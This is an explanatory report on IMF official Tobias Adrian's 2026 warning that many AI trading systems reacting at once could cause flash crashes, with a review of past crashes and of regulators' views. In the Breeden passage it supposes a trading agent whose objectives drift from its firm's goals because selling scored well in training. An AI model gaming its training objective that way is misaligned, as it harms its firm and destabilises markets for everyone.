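# Tobias Adrian's warning of market crashes from many AI systems reacting at once

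## What Adrian wrote and what the words mean

On 23 July 2026 Tobias Adrian, then the official in charge of financial markets at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published a warning about how artificial intelligence could cause flash crashes. These are deep falls in prices that happen within minutes or less, and much of the fall often soon reverses. Adrian (2026) wrote in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future flash crashes "may arise less from coding errors" than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information". In such a crash, many trading systems would receive the same news or price data and sell at the same moment, even if nobody had made a mistake or agreed to act together. Adrian asked central banks and financial supervisors, the public bodies that oversee banks and markets, to monitor AI-driven trading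 more closely.

The IMF lends to governments in difficulty and examines the soundness of its member countries' financial systems. Adrian had directed its Monetary and Capital Markets Department since 2017, after a long career at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and was already due to leave when the warning appeared. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Fmi*, an Italian news agency report of 8 June 2026, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had announced he would leave at the end of August. In September the IMF (2026) announced that Georgieva intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank to succeed him from 4 January 2027. Adrian seems to have kept a tie to the Fund, as Jeffery (2026) describes him as an IMF adviser in *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, an interview from late November.

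The warning appeared in a blog post under Adrian's own name, which discusses flash crashes in one sentence. The rest covers lending, payment and clearing systems, supervisors' own use of AI, and cyberattacks. Central Banking's report on the post, *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times*, led with policy, while a German news item, *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), put the crash in its headline. The New Zealand site interest.co.nz reprinted the whole post as an opinion article, *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*.

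### How selling moves a price

An exchange keeps a running list of offers from people and programs to buy or sell a share. Some offer to buy at 99.99 dollars, some at 99.98, and so on down, while the offers to sell are at higher prices. Anyone who wants to sell immediately has to accept the best offers to buy and, once those run out, the next best. Market depth is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Order flow is how much a trader or group buys minus how much it sells over a period.

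Suppose buyers stand ready to take 1,000 shares at every cent below 100 dollars. A fund that sells 3,000 shares pushes the price down to 99.97. Ten funds that each sell 3,000 shares in the same second push it down to 99.70, which is still a small drop. But if the buyers get scared and withdraw nine-tenths of their offers, leaving only 100 shares at each cent, the same 30,000 shares push the price down to 97.00. As a rule of thumb, the fall in cents equals the net selling divided by the depth, which is the number of shares it takes to move the price by one cent. A flash crash needs heavy one-sided selling, a sharp loss of depth, or (usually the worst case) both.

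The standard example is May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and then rebounded within minutes. IMF staff used it in an October 2024 post to show that automated trading can contribute to such events, even though it has made large markets faster and better at absorbing big trades. Prices can also shoot up suddenly, as US government bond prices did in October 2014 in what traders call a flash rally.

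Herding, the older word for traders moving together, strictly means that they make the same trades because they copy one another, but it is also used loosely for making the same trades for any reason. Adrian seems to use the loose sense when he writes that "Herding is not new, but AI can change its dynamics", since parallel reaction involves no copying. Each system responds directly to the information and would have sold even if it had been alone in the market. The difference affects what evidence an investigator can find. Copying leaves a record of one trader moving first and others following, and a conspiracy may leave messages, but parallel reaction would leave only many sell orders with nearly the same timestamp.

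Some textbook statistics show why likeness between traders matters so much. Take N traders, and let σ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the order flow from each. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if their trades are unrelated, 1 if they always trade alike. The typical size of their combined order flow is then

σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

With 100 traders and no correlation, the total is typically 10σ, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. It rises to about 33σ with a correlation of just 0.1, and to 100σ with perfect correlation. A resemblance too weak to notice in any pair of traders can therefore more than triple the net buying or selling that the market must absorb. A supervisor who checks each firm separately could find every one prudent and still miss this correlation.

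Human traders read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks, so the correlation ρ was never zero. Adrian's warning holds only if AI raises the correlation above what it would otherwise have been, at least on bad days, or makes equally correlated trades arrive so much faster that buyers have no time to step in.

### From fixed rules to trading agents

"AI systems" is a broad phrase, and computers have placed trades for decades. The oldest kind of trading program follows fixed rules that a person wrote, such as selling if the price drops two per cent in ten minutes. A coding error, the cause that Adrian expects to matter less, makes the program do something its author did not intend, and someone reading the code can in principle find the faulty line.

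Machine learning replaces the hand-written rule with a statistical one. Programmers choose the data and the goal, and the computer works out from past examples which patterns tend to come before a rise or a fall. The result is usually a signal, which is a forecast for a given share or bond. A person or another program then turns the signal into an order. In *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability*, a speech in Shanghai, Adrian (2024) said that the most advanced investment firms had used such methods for at least ten years. He uses "AI-based fund" to mean an investment fund whose holdings are chosen mainly by machine-learning models.

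Large language models are AI models trained on text. Analyzing a company's results or a central bank's statement used to be an analyst's job, but these models can do it within moments of publication. They may produce a summary for a human, a score for how good or bad the news is, or a recommendation to trade.

An AI trading agent goes further, deciding on trades and placing them with little or no human approval of each one. Economists dispute whether this is only a difference of degree. The Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, that handing decisions to an AI agent is more than a sophisticated form of algorithmic trading. His reason is what he calls asymmetric understanding. Agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may lack the concepts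 to express an agent's decision rule, so even full disclosure of the rule would not let them predict what the agent will do. If he is right, there is no faulty line of code for anyone to find. His argument is a theoretical one about how such systems represent the world, and he does not base it on observed trades.

Adrian does not say which of these systems he expects to cause the crash, and the mechanism differs between them. A language model that processes headlines reacts to news from outside the market. When a bad inflation figure is published, a thousand systems mark it as bad. A machine-learning model that works from prices reacts to the market itself. If some funds sell and the price drops, the others treat the drop as new information and sell, which lowers the price again. The phrase "the same information" covers both cases. The feedback through prices is more dangerous because it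 can continue after the systems have stopped reacting to the original news. It also does not require advanced AI, since simple fixed rules can produce it.

### The steps of the argument

Adrian begins by conceding that the effects of AI on trading are "largely positive" in normal conditions. He writes that it can improve liquidity (the ease of buying and selling without moving the price), lower the cost of trading and speed up price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. This makes his warning hard to test. If AI trading helps on most days and harms on a few, then years of calm and liquid markets are consistent both with his being right and with his being wrong.

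Adrian next writes that some AI-based funds "rebalance much faster than traditional strategies", meaning they change their holdings more often. This is the only step in his argument for which he refers to IMF analysis. The Fund's main work on the subject is a chapter by Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues (2024) in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*. Speed alone does not produce a crash, because fast funds with different opinions mostly trade with one another.

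Adrian writes that fast rebalancing amplifies price swings "when many models respond to similar signals". His warning depends on this condition, but he does not estimate how often models respond to similar signals or how alike their responses are. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the danger is remote or likely. This step in the argument needs evidence more than any other.

The sentence about future flash crashes follows from this. It is a forecast, worded with "may", and Adrian names no crash that AI has already caused. The phrase "less from coding errors" implies that coding errors have been an important cause of flash crashes until now. Adrian does not argue for that, and it does not fit well with examples he has used himself. In Shanghai he spoke of the selloff of 5 August 2024 in Japanese and American shares, which hedge funds reportedly made worse by acting at the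 same time when their algorithms detected a clear downward trend. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, and they often trade with borrowed money.) This parallel reaction happened two years before the warning, and in his account it involved no bug. So the forecast is better read as a claim that such reactions will become more frequent or more violent.

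Adrian then turns to opacity. After a bad day in the markets, even a sophisticated firm may struggle to explain what its own AI-based strategy did, which makes it harder for the authorities to see a danger building or to work out afterwards what went wrong. Opacity does not necessarily make a crash more likely, and its more obvious harm comes afterwards, when exchanges and supervisors have to decide what to fix. But it could also deepen the fall, because a firm that does not understand what its model is doing may switch it off, and if that model was supplying offers to buy, those offers disappear just when sellers need them. The IMF's summary of the October 2024 chapter said that AI models might all respond to a shock in a similar way, or might shut down when something unforeseen happens.

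Adrian concludes that "Policies need to catch up". He wants supervisors to gather better data on who uses which models. He also wants their stress tests, which estimate how firms or markets would fare in a severe hypothetical shock, to account for the speed of AI-based decisions and how they interact. These measures would supplement the existing requirements for financial firms to hold capital and cash against losses.

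Adrian qualifies his warning. He writes that AI's impact on trading has so far been "evolutionary rather than disruptive", although large banks, asset managers and hedge funds are adopting it at an accelerating pace. He also allows that well-governed AI could over time reduce human biases and "diversify decision-making", which could lower ρ in the formula above. He leaves open even the direction of the effect, which in his account depends on how firms and supervisors manage the technology.

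### How the view developed from 2024

Adrian had already made most of the July argument in his Shanghai speech of 6 September 2024, but with a different timeline. In the speech, he divided the effects of AI into efficiency gains, which he expected soon, evolutionary improvements to trading models, which were under way, and a revolution in which agents would trade autonomously, which still seemed far off to him. He said market participants were not comfortable with autonomous trading and wanted a human in charge for reasons of regulation, risk, liability and ethics.

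He did worry that markets might move faster and further than anyone had allowed for, which could force a rethink of leverage (investing with borrowed money) and of margin, the collateral that investors must put up against their positions. Besides August 2024, he recalled the events of May 2010 and October 2014, after which authorities introduced new reporting duties and new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price or index moves beyond a set limit. But he also thought earlier technology had deepened markets and often dampened swings in times of stress, and he expected AI to do the same. The IMF took much the same view in its chapter a month later. After asking firms and regulators, it concluded that most uses of AI extended existing trends and that larger changes were a concern for the medium to long term.

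Adrian gave agents more prominence in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), a speech on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. He asked whether existing safeguards would suit faster, broader and "more agentic" trading. He particularly feared that automation would spread from shares and major government bonds to markets with fewer buyers and no central exchange. Circuit breakers, and kill switches that shut off a malfunctioning program, may work less well there. These correspond to the markets in the numerical example above that start with 100 shares at each cent.

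At Sintra, Adrian also said that agents dealing with one another "may promote collusion", which supervisors may find hard to detect. The July post leaves this out. Collusion differs from parallel reaction because colluding systems adjust to each other and gain from it, while systems that react in parallel may all lose money. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was also worried about agents that month. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reported that she thought autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation.

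Adrian's view has therefore changed since 2024 mostly in how fast he expects the effects to come. He has not reported that agents now run a large share of trading, and the July post, published three weeks after Sintra, still describes the effects so far as gradual.

### Supplier outages and the AI investment boom

People also use "AI risk in finance" for two dangers that have little to do with many systems making the same trade.

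One is the failure of a shared supplier. In the July post, Adrian points out that many financial applications of AI depend on a small number of cloud, data or model providers. A technical fault, a cyberattack or a political dispute at one of them could hit many institutions at the same time. From outside, the result might look like a flash crash, because firms that cannot trade cannot buy. But in an outage something has broken and the systems stop, whereas in a parallel reaction every system is working as its makers intended. A backup supplier protects a firm against an outage, but it does not stop a working model from selling at the same moment as everyone else's.

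Both dangers stem from monoculture, a market in which many firms rely on the same or very similar models, data or suppliers. If half the market rented one model, it could fail for all of those firms at once, or give them all the same advice. Adrian adds that regulators could create a monoculture. Rules that favour a short list of approved AI providers, or that encourage firms to use similar tools, would make correlated failures more likely, even though each approved provider might be safer than the alternatives.

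The other danger is a fall in the price of AI companies, which could happen even if no investor used AI to trade. At Sintra, Adrian discussed the two dangers separately, starting with valuations. He said that American share prices, relative to fundamentals, had fallen from around the 95th percentile of their historical range earlier in the year to nearer the 80th. He did not see a classic bubble so far, because profits had been strong and investors still distinguished good firms from bad. ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount* quotes him at the forum as most worried by leverage among both the borrowers and the investors.

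That second danger dominated the IMF's comments on AI in October 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarised the Fund's new Global Financial Stability Report, its regular survey of threats to the financial system. The three threats in their title are a fall in AI-related asset prices, a sharper rise in governments' borrowing costs, and cyberattacks. Their summary does not mention AI trading. They are concerned about circular deals, in which large technology companies put money into AI firms that promise to spend it on the investors' own chips and computing. IMF staff examined 14 such deals since 2023 and counted about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*,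 explains that the investments lose value just when the promised revenue is in doubt. Georgieva returned to the subject that week, in an article covered by IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026), and again worried about debt and disappointing profits.

Another chapter of the October report, which the IMF had released a week early, comes closer to Adrian's theme. It covers hedge funds, whose assets grew from about 4 trillion dollars in 2013 to about 13 trillion in early 2026. Peck (2026), in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*, stresses their use of borrowed money in AI shares and US government bonds. Liu Yanan (2026), in *IMF：对冲基金快速扩张或放大市场风险*, a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency, explains that when prices fall, lenders demand more collateral and the funds have to sell to raise it. If many sell together, they push prices down further. Here too the funds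 sell at the same time, but they do so because of their lenders' demands, regardless of their models.

These dangers could occur together. Many trading systems might react at once to bad news about an AI company's profits, for example, and a fund that has borrowed heavily may have to keep selling after the first few minutes, when an ordinary flash crash would have begun to reverse.

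## What caused earlier sudden crashes

Regulators and economists investigated most of the big sudden crashes, so their findings are a way to test whether coding errors have mattered as much as Adrian's sentence implies. "Coding error" here means only a bug, which better programming would remove. Newspapers also use "glitch" for a trader typing the wrong number, or for a program correctly following a bad rule, which better programming would not fix.

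### A runaway program and a mistyped order

The clearest coding error happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that passes customers' orders on to the exchanges, began buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, traced the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router (*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013). A counter stopped this function from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether the old function still worked. In 2012 it installed new code that reused the old function's switch to turn on a new function, but a technician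 missed one of the router's eight servers. When orders carrying that switch reached the missed server, the old function started without its counter and kept sending orders for trades that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. The SEC (2013) fined it 12 million dollars. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

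This was ruinous for Knight, but it didn't cause a market-wide crash, because the router was buying some stocks and selling others instead of selling everything at once. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought a net 3.5 billion dollars' worth of 80 stocks and sold a net 3.15 billion dollars' worth of the other 74, so its net buying across the market was only about 350 million dollars. Knight's customers wanted to buy some stocks and sell others that morning, and the bug multiplied their orders.

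A typing mistake at Citigroup in London set off a sudden crash in European shares on 2 May 2022. A trader who wanted to sell 58 million dollars of shares entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about 7,700 dollars, so the order came to 444 billion dollars, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, the trader missed the error because the data feed behind the field used to check the order's value was down. The software multiplied the 58 million by minus one instead of by the index price, so the trader saw the expected figure of 58 million. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked past them. The London desk had no hard limit on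 the total size of such an order, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one for some nine years.

Other controls stopped more than half of the order. The rest, 189 billion dollars according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), went to an algorithm built to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. About 15 minutes after entering the order, the trader noticed a large and fast-growing short position and cancelled what was left. By then the algorithm had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares. The main Stockholm index had fallen by as much as 8 per cent in five minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Fortune (2022) put the fall in the Stoxx 600, a Europe-wide share index, at up to 3 per cent, and the loss of market value at about 300 billion euros. Most of the Swedish fall reversed the same day.

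A paper loss is much larger than the sales that produce it, because each new price revalues every share. Still, a fall of 8 per cent is large. It was a public holiday in Britain, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual. John Plassard, a director at the investment firm Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the mistake itself mattered less than "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". (A stop, or stop-loss order, is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level.) The two regulators write only that the drop coincided with Citigroup's sales. If Plassard is right, the typing error started the fall, and other firms' programs, working properly, caused much of the rest of it.

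The multiplication by minus one was the closest thing to a coding error in the episode, but it would not have caused any sales on its own. The cause was not obvious at the time. Fortune cited one early press report that blamed a miscalculated Nasdaq index and another that blamed bungled trades in Swedish shares.

### Sound rules that sold together

In October 1987, programs could all sell at once even when they worked as designed. Large investors were using a scheme called portfolio insurance to limit losses on roughly $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million, below which its value must never fall, and holds shares worth three times the gap between its current value and that floor. It starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94 million, the gap shrinks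 to $14 million, and the rule allows only $42 million in shares. The fund now holds $54 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million. This is prudent for one fund in a deep market, but if many funds do it, each fall in the price leads to more sales, whatever caused the first fall.

American share prices fell by about ten per cent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October 1987. In January 1988, a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported that portfolio insurers' formulas had called for about 12 billion dollars of sales over those days, but the insurers had sold only about 4 billion. Other traders could guess that the rest was coming and had reason to sell first. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The task force put much of the blame on the insurers' mechanical selling and on traders who anticipated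 it.

Portfolio insurance cannot fully explain the 1987 crash, because prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used it. Nor was 1987 a flash crash as this report uses the term, because the fall lasted all day and American shares took about two years to regain their earlier peak. The episode matters because the programs worked as their designers intended and still made the fall worse, even though they ran on 1980s computers and followed a simple rule.

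The losses of August 2007 are the closest historical match to what Adrian describes. They hit hedge funds that used statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. Because the two sides balance, a rise or fall in the whole market should have little effect on such a fund. From 7 to 9 August, many of these funds lost more than their models had treated as even remotely possible. The main American share index rose on the first two of those days.

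Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated what had happened without access to any fund's records. Using actual prices, they simulated a simple published strategy that buys the previous day's losing stocks and sells the winners with borrowed money. The simulated fund lost about a quarter of its value in three days and made most of it back on the fourth, much as real funds reported. Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold off a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a demand for collateral. Its sales moved prices against other funds with the same holdings, which then cut their own positions and moved prices further. The evidence is indirect, and they presented this explanation as a hypothesis. It has held up well, partly because the quick rebound fits forced selling much better than bad news about the companies.

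The managers of these funds had arrived at similar portfolios by studying the same data with similar methods, not by copying one another. Most seem to have discovered how similar their portfolios were only when they started losing money together. The indices showed little sign of these losses. Parallel reactions can therefore ruin a group of investors without causing a crash that anyone else would recognise, and a supervisor who watches only for falling indices could miss the damage.

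### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the most famous sudden crash for nearly five months. Their report, published at the end of September 2010, describes the selling almost second by second.

Share prices were already falling that day on worries about Greek debt. Most of the early action was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly 6 billion dollars in the morning to about 2.65 billion. At 2:32 a large investment manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, as protection against a further fall. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless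 of price or time.

High-frequency traders are firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold little at the end of the day. At first they bought many of the contracts, but from 2:41 they began to sell them, largely to each other. The joint report compares this to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds before the low point they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades added to the volume, and the selling program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster. It finished in about twenty minutes, while the manager had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount earlier in the year.

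Offers to buy E-Minis dropped to about $58 million, less than one per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price started to recover.

Individual shares fared worse. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had bought cheap E-Minis and sold the shares in the index, which spread the fall to those shares. Many firms' systems then automatically stopped trading because prices had moved further than their limits allowed, and people had to decide whether to switch them on again. Ordinary offers had disappeared, so some orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that firms post at absurd prices because the rules require them to offer something. Shares in large companies changed hands for a cent, and a few for 100,000 dollars. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more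 than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest, but by 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier prices.

No program in this account malfunctioned. The selling program followed a crude rule. The traders' systems cut their holdings when these grew too large, or stopped trading when the market became too volatile, as a prudent risk manager would have wanted.

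CME Group (2010), the exchange that ran the E-Mini market, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running, and that the sales were a genuine hedge. The figures are correct, but they are weak evidence that the sales had little effect on the price. The program had a target of 9 per cent of volume, so a share just under that is expected. Volume is also a poor measure of pressure on the price. High-frequency traders had a far larger share, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, while the manager only sold.

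In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader working on his own, with manipulating the E-Mini market by "spoofing", or placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see more sellers than there are. It alleged that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted on the blog of the broker Themis Trading, his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell during a cycle that ended at 1:40 p.m. in Chicago. He pleaded guilty in the criminal case, and the CFTC (2016) announced that he had admitted its allegations too.

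His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. That cycle of false offers ended at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall began, though the offers may have deterred buyers earlier in the afternoon. Economists who replayed the exchange's data thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the original explanation, a large sale while traders were nervous. Investigators had missed him altogether in their official 2010 account, and Themis Trading complained that they could have found him with an identifying code attached to every order.

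In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence that trading between markets broke down, so the large seller could no longer reach buyers elsewhere and depended on the few left in the E-Mini market. This would explain how a sale that was modest relative to all American share trading could do so much damage. One of the two later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the true cause was still not understood, and listed a technical glitch as a possible cause along with the big sale and the fraud. Nobody can rule out a bug, then, though none of the main explanations depends on one.

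### Two crashes without a clear trigger

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within twelve minutes, from 9:33 to 9:45 am. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and then recovered. That is a small move for the share market, but the market for US government bonds may be the deepest in the world. No news at that moment justified the move, though weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier.

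Five US authorities published a joint study in July 2015 and identified no single cause. They described heavy trading in a market whose depth had already shrunk that morning. High-frequency firms kept trading but offered smaller amounts, while some banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly stopped quoting. Each was protecting itself from a market it did not understand, and together they reduced its depth further.

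Sterling crashed in much the same way two years later. Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by nearly 10 per cent against the dollar in about 40 seconds, and most of the fall reversed within ten minutes (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, 2018). *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, attributes the crash to a combination of factors. Few people trade pounds at that hour. Banks that had sold their clients protection against a falling pound also had to sell more pounds as it fell, a mechanical response similar to portfolio insurance. Stop-loss orders added to the selling.

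In the speech *Market Functioning*, Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, adds that human and automated traders alike withdrew when the price began to swing, which counts against blaming machines alone. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* later measured one of the feedback loops. Dealers who trade currency contracts directly with clients take their prices from the main currency market, so the disorder spread to them. That made it harder for traders in the main market to hedge, and they pulled back further. The FCA estimates that this loop made trading conditions in the main market 12 per cent worse.

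The official report on sterling's crash could not rule out a typing error but found no "hard evidence" of one, according to The Independent. The cause therefore remains slightly uncertain, as it does for the 2010 crash. Even if there was a mistaken order, the mechanical selling and the lack of buyers would still be needed to explain how a single order moved a major currency by that much.

### One false headline

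The clearest example of many traders reacting to one piece of news came on 23 April 2013. Hackers broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and at 1:07 pm posted that two explosions had hit the White House and injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about one per cent in about three minutes, which took about $136 billion off the value of its companies. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices fully recovered within a few more minutes.

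Many people blamed programs that scanned news and social media for alarming words and sold when they found them. The speed of the fall makes that plausible, but human traders read the same message and had the same reason to sell, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the programs caused.

This was a parallel reaction to a single false input, and by far the mildest of the market-wide falls described here. The denial came quickly, and the false sentence gave funds no reason to keep selling once everybody knew it was false. Nothing in this episode resembled the demands for collateral of 2007 or the shrinking floor of 1987. True bad news could have had a different effect, since no denial would have turned the sellers back into buyers.

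### How much coding errors explain

Only one of these eight episodes, Knight's, began with a faulty program, and it did not cause a general fall in prices. The Citigroup case did, but a person's typing error triggered it, and the missing limits and other firms' sell orders probably did more harm than any code. In the other six, as far as investigators could establish, the programs mostly worked. The contrast in Adrian's sentence is therefore historically misleading, because market-wide crashes already usually came from working programs interacting with each other and with frightened people. The crashes he forecasts would happen in the same way.

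Adrian's contrast looks better if "flash crash" includes sudden moves in a single share, because trading errors may well account for many of those. Famous cases are a biased sample, since a fault that disrupts trading in one share for ten minutes rarely gets an official report. In May 2018, for example, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup desk sent an order to buy 2 million shares of one company into a closing auction without the matching sale. The closing price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the error cost the firm 2.7 million dollars. Citigroup's software had not checked orders against the exchange's size limit.

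Errors can easily start a sudden fall, but it usually becomes large because buyers withdraw and other sellers' rules trigger more selling. This can follow a mistake, a hedge, a false headline or nothing in particular. A mistaken order of the same size in a deep market on an ordinary morning might not have visibly moved the index. If so, reducing coding errors would remove some triggers but leave the market just as vulnerable to the others.

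After the Knight and Citigroup incidents, regulators could point to a missing test or limit, which a firm can add on its own. Such fixes would have done little to prevent the selling in August 2007, because each fund was trading within its own limits and often sold because of them.

Earlier crashes give less support to the other half of the sentence, about systems reacting "to the same information". Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues (2022), economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority and the Bank of Italy, write that flash events had become more frequent over the previous decade and usually happen without any significant economic news. If so, the information that programs share in a crash is mostly the falling price itself. AI systems would then cause trouble more often by reacting to the same price than by reacting to the same news, such as an inflation figure.

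### What AI could add

Language models could make news-driven crashes more common. The programs of 2013 could match a few alarming words, but today's models can interpret a court ruling or a central banker's hesitant answer, so many more texts can set off trades within seconds. The models might also be less likely to trade on false reports. A system that looked for a second source before selling would have found none on the afternoon of the White House message. But firms might not allow the extra seconds for that check, because the fastest seller gets the best price in a real emergency.

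At Sintra, though not in the July post, Adrian said that generative AI speeds up the writing and testing of trading strategies, so firms can bring them to market sooner and withdraw them sooner when they do not perform as expected. Sudden withdrawal turned heavy selling into a crash in 2010 and 2016. Faster writing is also a reason to doubt his forecast about coding errors. Knight's trouble came from an update that a second technician never reviewed. Firms that change their trading code more often will have more unreviewed updates, unless they use AI to check the code as much as they use it to write it.

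The opacity that worries Adrian would also make a crash harder to investigate. Investigators of the 2010 crash could read the selling program's instruction in plain English and see why it sped up, but they missed Sarao, and economists still dispute their findings. If a model had learned its strategy from data, investigators could instead rerun it on the day's prices to see whether it sold again, provided the firm had kept the exact version and all its inputs. If many models had reacted at once, investigators would have to repeat this test at dozens of firms and align their records to the fraction of a second.

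This also makes it hard to say when the first AI crash happens, or whether it already has. Adrian told the Sintra audience that high-frequency strategies in the most liquid markets already rely heavily on machine learning, so any sudden fall in those markets now involves some AI. Showing that AI made the fall worse is much harder, because it requires estimating what simpler programs would have done with the same prices. Neither the speech nor Adrian's July post cites an official finding that AI worsened a fall in 2025, 2026 or any earlier year.

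## The case that AI will make traders sell together

No official finding supports the view that AI will make traders sell together, so people who hold it argue from how financial firms choose and use these systems. They think firms that choose their AI separately will still end up with systems that respond alike, and that markets cannot absorb so many similar orders at once.

### What Breeden, Barr and Danielsson expect

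The worry predates today's trading agents. In 2024 Hyun Song Shin of the Bank for International Settlements said that reliance on "the same handful of algorithms" could worsen herding, runs and fire sales, which are forced sales at low prices (quoted in PYMNTS's *AI revolution poses opportunities challenges central banks BIS official says*). Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* whether firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability.

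In *Agents of change*, her speech at the Sintra forum on 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026) gave a short, conditional warning about agents that respond similarly to "the same prompts or triggers" when markets are under stress. She expected more damage if the agents' objectives drifted away from the goals their firms had set, a problem that AI researchers call misalignment. She gave no example, but an agent told to earn steady returns might have learned in training to sell everything at the first sign of trouble, because doing so scored well. A firm could tolerate one such agent, but a thousand would be a problem for the whole market. Breeden concluded that authorities must ask whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its own models well.

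In a speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), was more specific about why agents would respond alike. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to new information in similar ways. He also said that, even without bad news, many traders could make the same mistake at once if the models share a flaw or if somebody manipulates their shared inputs.

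Barr had already said in a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as InvestmentNews reported. It is less clear that people in the markets agree with him. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his Milan speech alongside a Federal Reserve survey from the previous week, in which 87 per cent of the contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. But the worries that Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and disappointing AI profits, and it was Barr who added herding.

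The most developed version of this argument comes from Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics who has written about AI and market stability since 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of teaching slides from August, Danielsson (2026) argues that most institutions will probably run the same few models, which will "harmonise beliefs and actions". He thinks people steady markets because they differ more from one another, so a seller can usually find somebody who disagrees. If institutions with the same model all see the same risk and sell, nobody is left to buy, and the price falls further than the news warrants.

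Danielsson does not measure how much more varied people are than models. His list of precedents includes August 2007, when human managers held similar portfolios, so his argument, like Adrian's, holds only if AI makes traders more alike than they already were.

### Why separate firms may end up alike

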